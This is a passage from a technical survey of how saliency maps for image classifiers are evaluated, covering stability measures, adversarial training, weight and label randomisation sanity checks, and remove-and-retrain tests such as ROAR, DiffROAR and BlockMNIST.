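A smoothness score can't show whether smoothing has kept what matters to the classifier's decision, since a uniformly grey map would be perfectly smooth but useless. Goh and colleagues measured noise by the average difference between neighbouring pixels in a map, at several resolutions, and also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the class score.

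### Different maps for nearly identical images

The same fluctuations make gradient maps unstable. Two photographs that look alike and get almost the same scores can have clearly different maps. In the wavy example, moving $x$ by 0.00314 changes the score by 0.00314 and the derivative by 20. Nielsen and colleagues consider it crucial that a small change to the input does not significantly alter the attributions when the decision stays the same. They also want the map to change if an attack changes the decision.

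*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* relates instability to curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. It considers a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. The gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so between two images $x$ and $x'$ only the factor $H'$ changes. It can change by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times the change in $w \cdot x$, which is itself at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Hence

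$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

Low curvature and small weights therefore guarantee stable maps, but the bound covers only one layer and does not apply to a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Still, it suggests changing the network instead of the map. When two maps from the same network differ, each can be the correct derivative of the score at its own image, and the difference is then information about the network.

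### Adversarial training

The most studied way to change the network is adversarial training. For each training image, the program first looks for a change $\delta$, with no pixel value altered by more than $\varepsilon$, that makes the loss as large as possible. It usually does this by taking several small steps along the signs of the loss gradient, pulling any value that exceeds the limit back to it. Then it updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

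$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The Taylor expansion gives one reason why this cleans up the maps. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst loss within the limit is about

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

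Every pixel to which the loss is sensitive now adds a penalty, so training favours sensitivity only where it reduces the loss by more than the penalty. Weak responses to the background and rapid fluctuations don't reduce it enough. This favours maps with a few bright pixels and many dark ones, and the bright pixels will lie on the object if the features that do reduce the loss enough belong to it. Kim and colleagues likewise took the cleaner maps of adversarially trained networks as a sign that ordinary networks retain features whether or not they are relevant. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also cites work by Zhang and Zhu, in which adversarially trained networks relied more on shape, to help explain why their maps are more structured.

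An adversarially trained network is a different classifier from the ordinary one, so its map can't explain the ordinary network's decisions. A cleaner map is also not enough to establish that the highlighted pixels are predictive. Testing that requires removing them and checking how the prediction changes.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, measured how adversarial training affects explanations and tried to improve on its results. The study used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). On each dataset, it compared a normally trained convolutional network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with a smoothing block near the input. The block blurs each feature map with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred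 maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps. Because the original maps also pass through, the block encourages smoothness but doesn't enforce it.

The study measured the maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 if all pixels are equally bright to nearly 1 if a single pixel has all the brightness. Relative output stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, using the largest value found among slightly altered images with the same prediction. Despite the name, lower is better. The figures below are for the plain gradient.

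| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
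| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, normal | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

On the two datasets of small images, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. On ImageNette, the only dataset with full-size photographs, accuracy fell by almost 30 points and the Gini index rose by only 0.03.

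The stability results depend on the measure. The study also added random noise to the images and used SSIM, an index of how alike two pictures look, to compare the maps before and after. By this measure, the normal networks were the least stable, adversarial training helped, and the smoothing block helped further. But relative output stability, another measure, got worse with adversarial training on all three datasets. The study presents this as a real trade-off, but the formula may account for some of it. The formula divides by the change in class scores, which adversarial training makes smaller. It also divides the change in each map pixel by that pixel's original value, which is close to zero for many pixels in a sparse map.

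The Gaussian block recovered some of the lost output stability but never reached the level of normal training. A median filter in its place did better than normal training on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) and ImageNette (2.55), though not on CIFAR-10 (2.54).

People preferred the smoother maps. In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images from the two smaller datasets, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Shown all three maps side by side, 58% of the students chose the smoothed network's as the most comprehensible. Several described the purely adversarial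 maps as sharper but incomplete. Even the best averages are only slightly above the middle of the scale, and the students couldn't check whether a map accurately reflected its network. The study didn't test vision transformers, and adversarial training can behave differently at larger scales, according to the study.

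## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

One way to check whether a saliency map reflects its network is to destroy what the network has learned and compute the map again. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests, one that randomises the weights and one that randomises the training labels. A network's weights and biases hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers leaves a network with the same layout but no knowledge of the task. If a method gives the same map for the trained and randomised networks, that map can't explain what the trained one learned or help show whether it relies on the lawn behind a dog.

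These tests can rule out a method whose maps stay the same after randomisation, but a method that passes may still be worthless. A program that ignored the network and output fresh random noise each time would get the best possible result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. It is also unsurprising that the plain gradient passes. In a linear classifier the gradient consists of the weights, so new weights automatically give a new map.

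### Randomising the weights and the labels

The cascading test re-initialises the model's layers with random weights, starting with the last layer and adding the next one down at each step until no learned weights remain. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. A second version re-initialises one layer at a time and keeps all the others as trained, to show which layers the map depends on.

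The label test trains a second network with the same layout on the same images, but with their labels shuffled, so that a coat may be labelled "sandal". Adebayo and colleagues trained these networks to over 95% accuracy on the training set, which a network can reach only by memorising the images. On new images, it does no better than chance. They then compared the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the true labels. They argue that an explanation that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random never explained the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

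The weight tests used Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which was re-initialised in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST. Drawing the random weights from a different distribution didn't change the results.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One version keeps the signs of the pixel values and the other takes absolute values first. This choice can reverse the result. For example, the maps (2, −3, 1, 0) and (−2, 3, −1, 0) have a correlation of −1 with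 signs and 1 with absolute values.

The third measure, SSIM, compares the maps in small windows. For windows $A$ and $B$ at the same position, it is

$$\frac{c + 2\,m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{d + 2\,v_{AB}}{d + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two windows, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances and $v_{AB}$ their covariance, while $c$ and $d$ are small constants. The first factor compares brightness and the second the pattern. The fourth measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the strength of the edges in each direction, and correlates the resulting histograms.

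The group compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find out what a low value looks like. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This confirms that unrelated maps score near zero, but the measures can't distinguish a map that has changed for a good reason from noise.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, also passed, and its maps became more disconnected in the label test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed nearly the same on every network and dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

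They also tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. When all its weights were randomised, its guided backpropagation map was almost identical to the trained network's. A doctor would see the bones clearly outlined in either map and might take this as evidence that the network had based its estimate on them.

In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero they still had positive values over most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

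Not all the measures support these verdicts. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM had passed, but on ImageNet its SSIM values stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation throughout the cascade. One reason may be that the SSIM of two flat, equally dark windows is 1, and a Grad-CAM map can contain large flat areas.

### Scrambled signs under a familiar outline

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible in the maps after many of the 17 stages of randomisation. The rank correlation between the original and later maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

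Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the pixel values. They multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients, and found that the structure of the image dominated the products. To see how large the effect can be, suppose 20% of the pixels in an idealised digit have the value 1 and the rest are black, with the value 0. Both products are zero on every black pixel. If pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black ones rank lowest in both maps, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. Keeping the signs puts the black pixels in the middle, between the random negative and positive values, and the correlation is 0.

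Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplier on an Inception network. Without it, SSIM after randomisation was roughly half as high, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. On a text classifier, both versions changed after randomisation. Each word there has many input values, and adding up their attributions lets positive and negative ones cancel. The group recommends viewing maps both with and without the multiplier.

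Whether integrated gradients passes the cascading test depends on how its maps are displayed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that the method passes if the maps keep their signs. That answers the charge that the method ignores the network's weights, but a reader who sees only absolute values may still be unable to tell a trained network's map from a randomised network's.

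### Edge detectors and recovered images

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness, using no classifier or training data. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Because objects have outlines, an edge detector highlights the bird in a photo of one, and a viewer may mistake those edges for the evidence the network used.

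The architecture of a convolutional network can produce edges in a saliency map even without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and the filter weights the left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by −1 and the right neighbour by 1. The filter's output is positive only at the third pixel, where it is −1 − 1 + 5 = 3, so only that ReLU is active. The gradient is therefore (0, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0), and the map is bright only around the edge, although the filter is untrained.

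A faint outline in a gradient map is thus weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the object. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image, doesn't remove the problem. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, its map in the cascading test ends up looking like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the stronger effect in guided backpropagation. They study a network with one convolutional layer of many random filters, followed by ReLUs and a fully connected layer with random weights. For each small image patch, only filters that match it to some degree are active. For a two-pixel patch with values (1, 0), a filter is active only if its first weight is positive. If the weights have a standard deviation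 of 1, the first weight averages about 0.8 among active filters and the second averages 0, so the average active filter looks like the patch.

Guided backpropagation blocks negative backward signals, so it adds up only the active filters that have positive factors. The sum approximately reproduces every patch, and so the whole image, whichever class the program selects. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. The plain gradient also includes active filters with negative factors, which cancel the common pattern and leave random noise. Nie and colleagues also prove that max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave in nearly the same way as guided backpropagation.

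The proof doesn't carry over directly to trained networks, whose weights aren't random. But guided backpropagation behaved as expected on a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, it gave almost the same picture for the top class and for classes picked at random, while the plain gradient map changed greatly. Even if a method's pictures are sharp, they don't explain the score for "tabby" if they look almost the same for an arbitrary class.

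### Images with a second object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but dispute that these experiments show which methods produce maps that don't. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same because nothing else in the image activates it. The two maps can then agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Many ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they show a single centred object.

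The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps of trained and random networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete images. On ordinary digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

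Another task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, with only one picture determining the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso for this trained network, but they highlighted both pictures for a random ResNet-18.

Guided backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the model. But the evidence consists of example maps, and it doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues' finding about classes. A network trained to ignore the baboon may hardly respond to it in its upper layers, so a method that shows whatever those layers respond to would omit the baboon even if the method couldn't distinguish between classes. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both methods they tried pass a fair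 version of it.

### Disputes over noise and the order of layers

Guided backpropagation does worse than the plain gradient in the cascading test but clearly better in tests that blur the highlighted regions and record how the prediction changes. Binder and colleagues set out to explain this contradiction and attribute it to the cascading test.

The first is that it favours noisy maps. Unrelated patterns have zero covariance, which makes the second factor in the SSIM formula small. Binder and colleagues proved that, if the covariance can't be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A noisy map therefore loses its similarity faster than a clean one when the weights change, even if both depend on the weights equally. The gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise, which gives the plain gradient an unfair advantage.

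The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should stay dark there after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a randomised unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, one three times as active as the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it only about 10% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed only in part, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

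They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument is convincing for the early stages of the cascade, but it defends guided backpropagation less well, because that method's maps persisted even after every layer had been randomised.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. Their first version randomises from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the original differences. Averaging the plain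 gradient over noisy copies also effectively turns it into SmoothGrad, so this version doesn't test the plain gradient itself.

Their second version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high if the values are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

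where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map of the random network. No method did best across the four combinations of network and dataset, and none reached the entropy of a random map. Entropy ignores where the values are, however. A map that moved all its bright pixels from the dog to the lawn would score zero.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the maps instead of the test. It compares the gradients of all the class scores and zeroes the pixels that this comparison marks as irrelevant to the chosen class. With this change, gradient times input passes the sanity checks. The paper also recommends gentler tests, because random weights and shuffled labels both alter a network drastically.

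### Recent versions of the test

Researchers still use the test, but in different versions whose results are hard to compare. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists randomisation of the whole network, of single layers, and of successive layers in either direction. The choice of version can change the result a great deal. For a method that explains distances between images, *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.92 after randomising only the fourth layer, but 0.02 after randomising successive layers from the top down to that layer, and −0.18 from the bottom up to it.

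*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of a VGG16 and found that plain saliency maps had an average similarity to the original maps of between 0.19 and 0.42 on three measures. The paper cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and measures the change in a map as one minus the absolute correlation between the original and new versions, so a map with all its signs reversed counts as unchanged.

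*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that produces masks of the pixels sufficient for a prediction. These masks can resemble the output of an edge detector, so the paper compares the masks for 100 ImageNet images before and after fully randomising the network. On average, the selected regions overlapped by only 4% of their combined area. The correlation between the masks was still 0.28, so some of their structure doesn't depend on training.

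*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a comparison with the raw input, which the original test lacked. Using integrated gradients on a weather-forecasting network and five sets of random weights, it compares the trained and randomised networks' maps with each other and with the input. If both maps resemble the input more than they resemble each other, any similarity between them probably comes from multiplying by the input. The original test could detect this effect only indirectly.

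## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

A method can pass the randomisation tests and still put its brightest pixels in the wrong places. A more direct check is to remove the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how much worse the classifier does.

### The deletion test

The deletion test ranks an image's pixels by their brightness in the saliency map. The tester replaces the top 10%, say, with a neutral value such as black or the average colour, runs the network again and records the probability of the original class. Repeating this for larger fractions gives a curve, which should fall steeply if the ranking is good. The insertion test starts from a blank image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the probability rises.

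Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead of the class score. They interpret the scores as densities, so in their view a lower score means that the blanked image is less typical of the class, though the network may still classify it just as confidently.

The test takes little compute, and researchers still use it. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* compares methods, with the plain gradient among the baselines, by their insertion and deletion curves. It tests them on a ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of the CLIP versions is a vision transformer. The paper divides each image into 64 regions and removes whole regions instead of pixels. Its strongest methods search for regions by masking the image and keeping the masks that give a high probability, so they optimise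 nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures. This gives them an advantage over a gradient.

### Why blanked images mislead

A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on images with thousands of blank pixels. If blanking the highlighted pixels lowers the class probability, those pixels may have been important, or the network may perform poorly on such unfamiliar images.

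Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. But new networks that they trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so most of the first network's fall in accuracy came from the unfamiliar images.

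Removing random features can lower the class probability more than removing the features an explanation method ranks highest. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the top 10% of features according to ten explanation methods. On MNIST, some methods clearly did better than random removal. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, random removal lowered the probability more than most of the methods did. A separate detector flagged 10.15% of the original CIFAR-10 test images as unlike the training data, but 64.24% of the images with features removed. The researchers suggest that the blanks may act like an adversarial attack. This is a particular concern for the plain gradient, because its bright pixels are scattered and removing them leaves scattered blanks. A steep deletion curve may then partly reflect how much the pattern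 of blanks disrupts the classifier.

Changing the details of the test doesn't solve the problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) cites earlier work that found low agreement among tests that don't retrain the network.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It has three steps:

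1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the blanked training images, and measure its accuracy on the blanked test images.

The new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, so the blanks themselves no longer cause errors. If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random ones.

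They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew which inputs were informative. Each example had 16 numbers, of which only four depended on the class, and all 16 shared a source of noise. They removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. This was probably because the model had used the uninformative numbers to subtract the shared noise from the informative ones, and blanking them disrupted the subtraction. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the four informative numbers.

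The main experiment used five ResNet-50s for each ranking and removal level, on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of food. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level and on all three datasets. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than random. An edge detector did as well as these methods or better. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants far outperformed random rankings. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other takes their variance.

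The plain gradient in this comparison kept its sign, so the result isn't a verdict on gradient maps in their usual form, though readers often take it as one. The test removed the pixels with the largest positive derivatives first and those with the most negative derivatives last. After 90% of the pixels had gone, those left had the most negative derivatives, and the score may be very sensitive to them. Gradient maps usually rank pixels by the magnitude of the derivative, as does the squared gradient, which Hooker and colleagues tested separately. The squared gradient did slightly better than random. (Squaring couldn't have changed the ranking if the plain gradient had already dropped its sign.) This is the result that applies to ordinary gradient maps, and it is still poor for a method that uses the trained weights.

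### What a retrained network can show

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the test as more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features than a measurement of a particular model. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their muzzles and ignores their ears. A faithful map highlights the muzzle. But if ears are just as informative, a network retrained without muzzles will learn to use ears and stay accurate, so the faithful map will score badly.

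Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or others may have carried the same information. They test several levels of removal because accuracy should drop sharply once no copy of the information remains. That works only if the map ranks all the copies highly. A faithful map need not do so for ears that the network didn't use, so a good ROAR result is stronger evidence than a bad one.

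The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map highlights the strokes of a handwritten seven and the tester paints them grey, the grey area is shaped like a seven. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and two responses to it. ROAD (remove and debias) changes the values that replace the removed pixels, and Eval-X measures the fall in accuracy on a substitute network trained to classify randomly masked images.

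*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's trends depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of how good the model or the explanation is. It recommends reporting the maps' total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, alongside the ROAR results. This could matter partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels loses less than removing a solid patch. Even so, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls retraining one of the more defensible criteria for faithfulness, because it controls for the model's unfamiliarity with blanked images. Retraining takes so much computation that it has mostly been limited to small experiments.

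### DiffROAR: the brightest pixels against the darkest

ROAR compares a map's highest-ranked pixels with random ones. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked ones. They wanted a more direct test of the assumption behind gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the prediction.

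For a chosen percentage $k$, they made one copy of the dataset that kept only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradient magnitudes in each image, and another that kept only the $k$% with the smallest. All other pixels became zero. They trained a new network on each copy, with the same architecture as the original, and subtracted the test accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

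DiffROAR is positive when the bright pixels are more useful for predicting the class than the dark ones, as the assumption requires, and negative when the dark pixels are more useful. If networks reach 60% accuracy on the brightest fifth of the pixels and 70% on the darkest fifth, DiffROAR is −10 percentage points. A random ranking gives zero on average, and at $k$ = 100% every ranking gives zero because the two copies are identical.

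They applied the test to four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which contains 80,000 ImageNet pictures grouped into ten broad classes. They averaged the results over five runs. They also tested adversarially trained versions of each network.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR after ordinary training | DiffROAR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
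| SVHN | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive at every level below 100% | Positive, and about 10 to 30 points higher when 10% of pixels are kept |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers | No better than random at most levels | Positive at every level below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative when under 40% of pixels are kept | Broadly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative when under 40% of pixels are kept | Broadly positive |

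For the two ordinary ResNets, the darkest pixels were therefore more useful for learning the classes than the brightest ones. Allowing larger attacks during adversarial training increased DiffROAR further on all four datasets.

Some of the earlier explanations for bad results don't apply here. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by magnitude, so the sign of the gradient can't be responsible. The results also held for gradients of the loss, so the arbitrary function that can be added to all the class scores isn't the cause either. Changing the architecture or the retraining settings made no essential difference. Without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent across architectures, especially when few pixels remained.

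The objections to retraining still apply. Shah and colleagues defend the procedure by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers, but a new network can still use pixels that the original ignored. The shape of the mask can also reveal the class. At $k$ = 50% the two masks are exact opposites and contain the same clues, but they may not at the lower levels, where the negative values occur. The arrangement of the pixels could also matter if the dark ones are more spread out. DiffROAR shows that large gradients don't mark the most informative pixels in these datasets, but it can't show with certainty which pixels the original ResNets used.

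### BlockMNIST

To remove this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the class was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of straight and slanted lines unrelated to the class. As in ordinary photographs, the object can appear in different places, and the rest of the image contains edges that resemble parts of the object.

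Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks weren't relying on its pattern. Yet the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary fully connected network highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

A control experiment changed only the placement, using a dataset called BlockMNIST-Top in which the digit is always in the upper block and the null block is below it. The ordinary networks' gradients now highlighted the digit and not the null block, so the edges in the null block's pattern can't explain the earlier result by themselves.

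Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images in the dataset have their informative features. In BlockMNIST, half the images have the digit on top, so the network has to respond to digit-like changes in the top half even when the current image has its digit at the bottom. In BlockMNIST-Top, no image has a digit at the bottom, so the network can ignore the bottom half. They also report similar results for other digits and for more than two classes, as well as experiments that ruled out several competing explanations.

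The gradients are correct here, as they were for the random patches that Kim and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 images, but it is a mistake to infer that the network used the pattern in the null block to recognise the digit. The map for a photograph of a dog on a lawn could mislead in the same way. The lawn may be bright in the map because dogs in other training images stood in that part of the picture.

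### A theorem about feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern for one class or the negative of that pattern for the other. Every block also contains a little random noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

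The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units, with both layers trained by gradient descent. It relies on Chizat and Bach's earlier result that if this training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest correct score as large as possible for weights of a fixed overall size. The theorem also requires the noise strength to be below $1/(10d)$ when the pattern has length 1. Under these conditions, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, for every input, has the same nonzero magnitude on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. The gradient correctly excludes the blocks that are never informative, but it doesn't distinguish the block that contains the pattern from the others that might have.

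The smallest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the rest are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five. Shah and colleagues trained an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, and its gradients also gave the five numbers equal weight. The same network was capable of gradients that single out the nonzero number, since it produced them after adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per number.

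A small calculation suggests why. If the input has a 1 in third place, an attacker can lower it to 0.65 and the other four relevant numbers to −0.35. The sum is then 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. The following function resists the attack:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5}\big[\text{ReLU}(x_j - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(-x_j - 0.5)\big]$$

This classifier ignores every number between −0.5 and 0.5, so after the attack its score is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, still on the correct side. Its gradient on the original input is 1 for the third number and 0 for all the others. Making the classifier resist small changes in the empty positions therefore also removes those positions from the map. But its score on the original input is 0.5, half that of the plain sum, so training that favours large margins may favour the sum. Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage in larger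 networks.

The theorem shows that one max-margin classifier leaks, but not that all of them do, and it doesn't extend to deeper or convolutional networks. The evidence for deeper networks is experimental and comes mainly from the ResNet-18 on BlockMNIST. Nobody knows exactly which pixels are informative in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 photographs, so leakage there remains a plausible hypothesis.

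The kind of leakage in the theorem also can't explain negative DiffROAR values by itself. In the theorem's data, the pattern is always in the brighter half of the blocks. Keeping that half would allow 100% accuracy and keeping the darker half only 50%, so DiffROAR would be +50 points. For DiffROAR to be negative, something else must make the informative pixels darker than the rest, or make the dark pixels easier to learn from.

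### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that much of ROAR's bad result comes from the sign of the attributions. Suppose huskies and malamutes share a feature that is stronger evidence for malamutes. The feature can get a high attribution in malamute images and a negative one in husky images. Removing the highest-ranked features then deletes it from the malamutes but leaves it in the huskies, so the retrained network can reliably use it to identify huskies.

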